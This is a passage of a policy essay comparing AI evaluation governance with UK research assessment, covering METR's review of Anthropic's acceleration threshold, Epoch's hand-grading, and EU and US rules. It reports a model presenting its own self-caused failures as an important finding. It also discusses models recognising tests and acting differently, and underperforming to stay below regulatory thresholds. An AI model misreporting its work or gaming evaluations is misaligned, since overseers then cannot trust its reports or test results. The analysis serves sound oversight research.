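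Readers cannot see most of the rest. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR also guessed that AI itself caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that the reasons for thinking AI was mainly responsible were among the redactions. (Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the full version.)

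Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a respectable reason, since someone worried about the pace of AI would not want to help other companies go faster. But a company guarding its trade secrets would redact the same passages, and an outsider cannot tell which motive decided a given case.

METR did get some transparency about the redactions. It could disclose whether Anthropic had used its power to redact and whether any finding depended heavily on hidden material, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. An earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), had weaker terms. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic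 redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives Anthropic credit for allowing the study. He would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts them as a condition of getting it, and suggests that Congress demand the full version. This seems a fair judgement of the company, but the arrangement is weaker as a model for governance because the next developer can refuse.

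The REF's organisers also withheld information by destroying the grades of individual outputs. But that was the organisers' decision, and no university could redact a panel's findings about its own physicists. A transparency principle for AI could make an exception for evidence that must stay confidential, but require someone other than the developer to decide which evidence qualifies.

### What could take the place of peer review

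An outside evaluator who sees confidential evidence has to interpret it, and the public has to trust that interpretation. In research, peer review already had that trust, so *The Metric Tide* could advise universities to let experts overrule metrics.

The nearest equivalents in AI are audits and red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) find that both still fall "woefully short" of systematic assessment and accountability. Their group included staff of Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, so the criticism comes partly from inside the industry. They want institutions comparable to the US agencies that test medicines and cars, and they expect these to be expensive. In 2022, a single run of Stanford's HELM test suite on 30 models took 20,000 hours of processor time and cost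 $38,000 in fees to developers, even though two companies let the testers use their models for free.

Another candidate is to have workers grade an AI model's attempts at their own jobs. Epoch AI has tried this with its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an October round in which six models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research. The graders used the criteria they would apply to an employee. Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each met 65% of the criteria on average, and every output would have been sent back or revised if a person had submitted it.

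Only a knowledgeable reader would catch some of the faults. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on the length of other models' output that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A benchmark that checks whether the code runs would have passed the experiment.

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in the next round, in November, neither model met the standard for employees, and GPT-6.2 Astra's average of 65% was 17 points below Fable 5.2's. A company choosing between them for similar work would have learned little from the index.

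Part of the reason may be that an index hides differences between fields. In Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, the earlier GPT-6 Astra leads Fable 5.1 166 to 164 overall but trails it 164 to 167 on software engineering. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the two models tied when Epoch's staff graded them by hand.

Some of the 17 points could also be luck. The October round had 11 tasks. If November's had about as many, and the gap between the two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, the average gap would have a standard error of 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. Fable 5.2 would then probably be better at this work, but its true lead could be from about 2 to 32 points.

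Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) ranked the models differently in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*. They put GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks built with 14 specialist partners, in fields from chip design to law, although they too found it weak at software engineering. Both results may well be right, since the tasks differ. But Epoch's graders apply Epoch's standards, and there is no agreement on whose standards a regulator should use. The REF at least had panels for each field. Epoch's staff also have a personal stake in a test of whether AI can do their jobs.

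Even expert judgement gets turned into a number, and the choice of number can greatly change the result. In the Remote Labor Index, people compare an AI agent's work on freelance projects with a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did at least as well as the professional on 15.8% of projects, compared with 2.5% for the best agent when the index began. The index scores each project as a whole, whereas Epoch counts the criteria met. A model that met 65% of the criteria on every task but never satisfied the client would score 65% by Epoch's method and zero on the index.

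Hand grading of this kind deserves more weight than a benchmark in deciding whether to give a model a particular job. It does not yet warrant the general authority that The Metric Tide gave to peer review, and a humility principle for AI would need to specify the experts and their ties to the developer.

### Thresholds as a check on interested experts

There is also a case for trusting experts less. The people who know a model best usually work for its developer, and an unwelcome conclusion may mean delays and lost sales for them. If they decide only after seeing the evidence, they can nearly always find a reason to carry on. A threshold fixed in advance limits their freedom to do so. On this view, the review's version of humility would leave the final decision to people who often have a stake in it.

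Anthropic's *Risk Reports*, in which the company assesses the dangers of its own models, give some support to this worry. The February 2026 edition relied partly on a survey asking staff how they used the models. METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. METR considered the survey weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because earlier METR research had found that people answer such surveys inaccurately.

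The company also has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress. According to Cotra, Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, though "not yet by a factor of 2".

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less definite in an unpublished version of its August report. The central estimate there was just under two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of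 the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

Applying the threshold still required judgement. Anthropic, the company under evaluation, chose the indicators and the baseline period, and decided whether to round 1.97 up. METR's own estimate ran from 1.5 to 2.8, so no one could have said for certain whether the true figure was above or below two. But the threshold gave METR a definite figure to dispute, which it would not have had if Anthropic had promised to act only when AI made its research "much faster".

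Cotra reports that in early November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra compares METR's findings with the company's policy and argues that Anthropic had already crossed it. An expectation is enough to meet the threshold, so the disagreement is partly about when a company's view of its own near future counts as an expectation. Anthropic's staff are best placed to judge that, but a threshold is supposed to restrain their judgement. Most of the key evidence is redacted, so outsiders can do little to check that judgement.

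The episode supports a one-sided rule in which expert judgement, including a forecast, is enough to trigger precautions early, but a developer's own experts cannot dismiss a number that has plausibly reached the limit. Under this rule, the private August report would already have counted as a crossing. False alarms would be frequent when estimates are this uncertain, so the first response to a crossing should be modest, such as an outside review.

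A threshold also restrains a developer only until the developer changes it. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists in its contents an "Updated threshold for automation of AI R&D" among the changes since the previous report.

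## Whether voluntary principles change what institutions do

Anthropic could change its threshold because the threshold was its own policy. The Metric Tide had a similar weakness, since universities were free to ignore its recommendations. How universities responded over the next eleven years helps show how much voluntary principles change what institutions do, and when those principles need to be backed by money or law.

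### What universities did

The Forum for Responsible Research Metrics, which the review had recommended, began work in September 2016, with members from funders, universities, publishers and data companies. At the end of 2017 it surveyed British research organisations about the principles in DORA, the Leiden Manifesto and The Metric Tide. According to the Forum's *UK Progress towards the use of metrics responsibly* (2018), 63 of the 96 respondents agreed with The Metric Tide, but 75 had no policy on metrics. Asked what they had done about the principles, 52 described some action, 11 had taken none and 33 gave no usable answer. The Forum considered the action comprehensive in only four cases.

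These figures are rough because organisations chose whether to reply and some may have replied twice. Twenty-one respondents reported having signed DORA, although only 17 UK universities had signed by the following February. The organisations that replied were probably more interested in the subject than those that didn't, so the count of four is more discouraging than it would be from a representative sample.

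The number of UK universities that had signed DORA rose from three in July 2015 to 26 in July 2018. This count is itself an indicator of responsible behaviour, and one respondent's comment suggests that it is a poor one. The respondent's organisation had not signed because it could not yet make the necessary changes and did not want to pay "lip service". When it asked existing signatories, most said that they regarded DORA as a statement of intent and might never fully comply. The organisation was now reconsidering its decision not to sign.

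Some respondents described specific changes. One asked job candidates to describe their four best papers and their contribution to each, and used only metrics adjusted for subject. Another barred journal-based indicators from judgements of research quality. These answers describe policies, and the survey did not cover whether hiring panels followed them.

Curry, Gadd and Wilsdon (2022), in *Harnessing the Metric Tide*, revisited the 2015 review for the UK's funding bodies. Their first recommendation was "Put principles into practice", and their fifth was to avoid an all-metric REF. In Research Professional News, they reported visible progress on almost all of the 2015 recommendations, including clearer guidelines on the use of numbers in the 2021 REF. They also said that a fully working open data infrastructure still did not exist, and that there were concerns that some institutions had not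 turned the principles into credible action. Wilsdon had chaired the original review and was partly assessing his own work, which makes the shortcomings they reported more persuasive than the progress.

University league tables were one reason for the slow progress, because they gave even universities that had signed the declarations good reason to care about citations. In an article for the higher education site Wonkhe, Gadd, Wilsdon and Curry describe university leaders asking how they could give up citation-based assessment when their own rankings depended on citations. The government added to the pressure by offering a special visa to graduates of universities that appeared in at least two of three international rankings.

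### What the funding bodies could decide for themselves

The funding bodies write the rules of the REF, so they could keep the expert panels without having to persuade universities. The government reopened the question of metrics after the 2015 election, but a review chaired by Lord Stern also supported peer review in 2016. The funding bodies kept the panels for the 2021 REF.

The next round will also use expert panels. The guidance from REF 2029 (2025), which its organisers finalised in November 2026, provides for panels in 34 subject areas and results in December 2029. Research outputs will count for 55% of a result, engagement and impact for 25%, and "strategy, people and research environment" for 20%. The results will guide the distribution of about £2 billion a year.

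With that much money at stake, a change in the rules can change what universities do. Under earlier rules, a university could gain by hiring researchers who had already published strong work elsewhere. REF 2029 (2025) restricts this in a guidance module last updated in January 2026. A university can generally submit an output only if it employed one of the authors when the output appeared or while the research was under way. This is an example of reflexivity backed by funding, since the organisers saw how their own assessment might distort hiring and changed it. A university may claim an exception for works of unusual length or long preparation if it hires the author within five years of publication, so a historian with a major book is still an attractive late recruit.

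The environment element shows how hard it is to target such an incentive. Haldane (2026), in *Does the final shape of REF 2029 answer its culture critics?*, recalls that the first plans promised a tightly defined questionnaire focused on "demonstrable outcomes". The final version asks for 10,000-word statements from both the university and each unit. The university's statement makes up 60% of the element, or 12% of every unit's total result, so senior managers have a reason to take it seriously. But panel members complained after the 2014 round that judging such statements partly meant judging the writing, and long statements may bring that problem back. Stroobants and Theunissen (2026), in *In the final REF guidance, the devil is not in the detail*, ask whether the descriptions of each quality level will reward universities that learn and reflect, as the guidance encourages them to do.

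Institutions may also start using AI to score research. Thelwall (2026), in *Large language models and responsible research evaluation*, cites evidence, much of it from his own studies, that language models' scores agree with expert grades better than citations do in most fields. Cost is part of the appeal, since the last REF cost £471 million, or about £7,000 for each researcher. But only £24 million went on the expert review, so replacing the reviewers would save little unless universities also had less to prepare. Thelwall builds on the Leiden Manifesto because he thinks The Metric Tide adds no principles of evaluation to it. He keeps the manifesto's ten principles and adds two, to weigh a method's costs against its benefits and to obey copyright law. He also warns that researchers may start writing papers to get high scores from the model. In this use, AI replaces the citation count as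 the measure, whereas in AI evaluation it is the thing being assessed, as the department is in research assessment. Evaluators can compare AI's scores for research with expert grades, and a mistake harms the researcher. When they assess AI itself, there are often no expert grades to compare with, and a mistake is more likely to harm the people who rely on the model.

### Who could compel AI developers

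The UK's funding bodies design the research assessment and pay universities according to its results. Nobody has quite the same power over AI developers, who get most of their money from customers and investors, so a government that wants better evaluation mostly has to threaten fines or keep products off the market.

Article 51 of the European Union's AI Act classifies a general-purpose model with "high-impact capabilities" as posing systemic risk. Its developer must then evaluate the model and report serious incidents, among other extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations). The European Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk using the criteria in Annex XIII, which include benchmark results, model size and number of users. Fines can reach 3% of a developer's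 worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

These rules reverse the incentive in the REF, where a university always wants a higher grade. A developer near the threshold would gain from a lower score on any benchmark that could bring extra duties, so evaluators would have to watch for models that underperform as well as for inflated scores. Computing power is harder to fake, but it is only an indicator of capability. Suppose a model needs 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, and its developer then finds a way to train an equally capable one with half as many. The second model needs only 0.75 × 10²⁵ and falls below the threshold. The Commission could still designate it, but would have to rely on evidence such as benchmarks.

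Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, read it as a requirement to benchmark accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. But it requires only an "appropriate" level of each. Providers must state their accuracy metrics in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks. The article's effect therefore depends largely on who writes those benchmarks and who decides what level is appropriate.

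The EU also has a code of practice for general-purpose models. Like DORA, it is voluntary, but developers that sign it can use it to show that they meet their legal duties under the AI Act. Developers that refuse have the same duties and must show compliance another way, whereas universities that declined to sign DORA did not have to show anything instead.

American states have concentrated on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for those reports. It applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. The fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, less than 0.2% of any covered developer's annual revenue. A developer could easily afford that but might still fear the publicity.

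Illinois goes further and will require annual independent audits from 2028. These could give outsiders a regular right to examine a developer, whereas METR could review Anthropic only with the company's agreement. But if auditors check only that a developer followed its own framework, the developer will still be choosing the tests.

Governments have also begun to agree on what a good evaluation looks like. Nine countries and the EU belong to a network of official AI institutes, founded in November 2024. Its members met in San Diego in 2025, and the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight points of agreement:

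- Evaluators should decide what an evaluation is for before they design it.
- They should report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the work.
- They should match the test conditions to the purpose, for example by looking for a model's best performance or its typical performance.
- They should check the quality of results, for instance by reading transcripts.
- They should report each evaluation separately.
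- They should make the main findings clear to people who are not specialists.
- They should estimate uncertainty and make tests realistic.
- They should consider different languages and cultures.

Much of this resembles The Metric Tide's principles of robustness, transparency and diversity, and the network's version of transparency serves outsiders as well as the developer being evaluated. But reflexivity is missing, because none of the eight points commits evaluators to review or retire a test. The members also left open how much evaluators should disclose when their methods could help someone reproduce a dangerous capability.

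The network itself has no power over developers, although some of its members do. In that respect it resembles the British forum more than the funding bodies. Its principles will probably have most effect where a regulator makes them a legal duty or a large customer writes them into a contract.

### Keeping the tests honest

A law can require a developer to run a test, but the test may still stop being informative. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a summer 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, compares this danger to the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that recognised an emissions test and made the car run more cleanly until it was over. AI developers could do the same, and a model may also learn to perform for a test without anyone intending it.

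Gasser and colleagues overstate how quickly models adapt when they describe it as happening immediately, during an evaluation. Developers normally use test results to train later versions, which takes time, and the test itself does not usually retrain the model. But a model that recognises a test can behave differently during it, so their conclusion does not depend on the claim about speed.

Gasser and colleagues propose that institutions study why tests fail instead of only replacing them. Suppose a hospital buys AI systems according to their scores on a medical benchmark. Over two years the scores rise from 60% to 90%, but the systems make serious errors in the hospital at the same rate. The usual response is to write harder questions. They would also ask why the hospital expected the scores to predict errors, which the management theorist Chris Argyris called "double loop learning".

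They want independent reviewers to check regularly whether each test still measures what it should. Warning signs would include sudden saturation, contamination and a growing gap between scores and results in real use. They also want evaluators to have different incentives, so that a developer cannot easily win them all over. Every major evaluation framework would have a sunset clause, which would make it invalid unless someone revalidated it. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep an old test. Akhtar and colleagues recommend conditions for retiring benchmarks, which could work alongside the clause because a benchmark may fail well before its expiry date.

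Evidence from real use is essential but scarce. Gasser and colleagues cite a March 2026 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which found that testing before release had become sophisticated while monitoring afterwards remained underdeveloped. The EU's AI Act requires such monitoring for high-risk systems, but Gasser and colleagues point out that it does not settle what to do when the monitoring becomes predictable.

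Gasser and colleagues prefer rules about who decides, and on what evidence, to fixed numerical targets, because such rules can still apply when a metric fails. But that flexibility also lets a developer relax an inconvenient limit and call the change "learning". METR could hold Anthropic to account partly because the company had committed to a number. A body that revises tests should therefore be independent of the developers, and a threshold should stay in force until that body has published its reasons for changing it.

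Branford and Kraft doubt that better management of benchmarks would be enough. They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who argued that ordinary, well-meant conduct can add up to injustice when institutions reward some groups at the expense of others. Researchers work to improve scores on benchmarks they did not choose, and the companies with the most computing power gain most from this. Work on less widely spoken languages attracts little attention because the popular benchmarks are mostly in English. No one need have intended this, but Branford and Kraft consider it avoidable because the large companies have the power to change it.

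OpenAI paid for the creation of the FrontierMath benchmark, but this became public only when the company used the benchmark to advertise its o3 model. OpenAI had promised not to train on the questions, but only verbally. Outsiders could not tell whether it had misused them, and these facts do not prove that it did.

They propose democratic oversight as a remedy. Regulators would provide places where the people affected by an AI system could debate how to judge it, and would require repeated evaluations specific to a place and use. They consider public voting on sites such as Chatbot Arena inadequate because it gives people no say in the criteria, and companies can use the votes to improve their products. Curry and colleagues' second recommendation, "Evaluate with the evaluated", is similar in spirit. Applied literally to AI, however, it would give developers more influence over their own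 tests, even though the people who most resemble the researchers in a REF submission are those who have to live with an AI system's decisions.

Branford and Kraft are less convincing when they claim that many prominent benchmarks do nothing except mislead the public and exclude outsiders. A flawed benchmark can still rank models correctly, as Hardt's work on ImageNet suggests, and its flaws aren't evidence that the models are weak. Local evaluation would also make models harder to compare. If 50 hospitals each set their own criteria, a small developer might have to pass 50 assessments, which a large competitor could afford more easily. Unless the hospitals shared some of the work, this could strengthen the companies whose power worries Branford and Kraft.

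Both proposals would involve affected communities, but they differ over who should have the authority to decide that a test has failed. Branford and Kraft's approach has a clear advantage for a hospital's AI system, because nurses and patients may notice problems that a national body would miss. It works much less well for a model that might help someone build a biological weapon, because few people have the expertise to judge the danger and it would be unsafe to show the questions to everyone affected. A specialist body of the kind Gasser and colleagues describe would be better suited to that case. Neither Gasser and colleagues nor Branford and Kraft explain who would pay for the work or what would happen to a developer that refused to cooperate.
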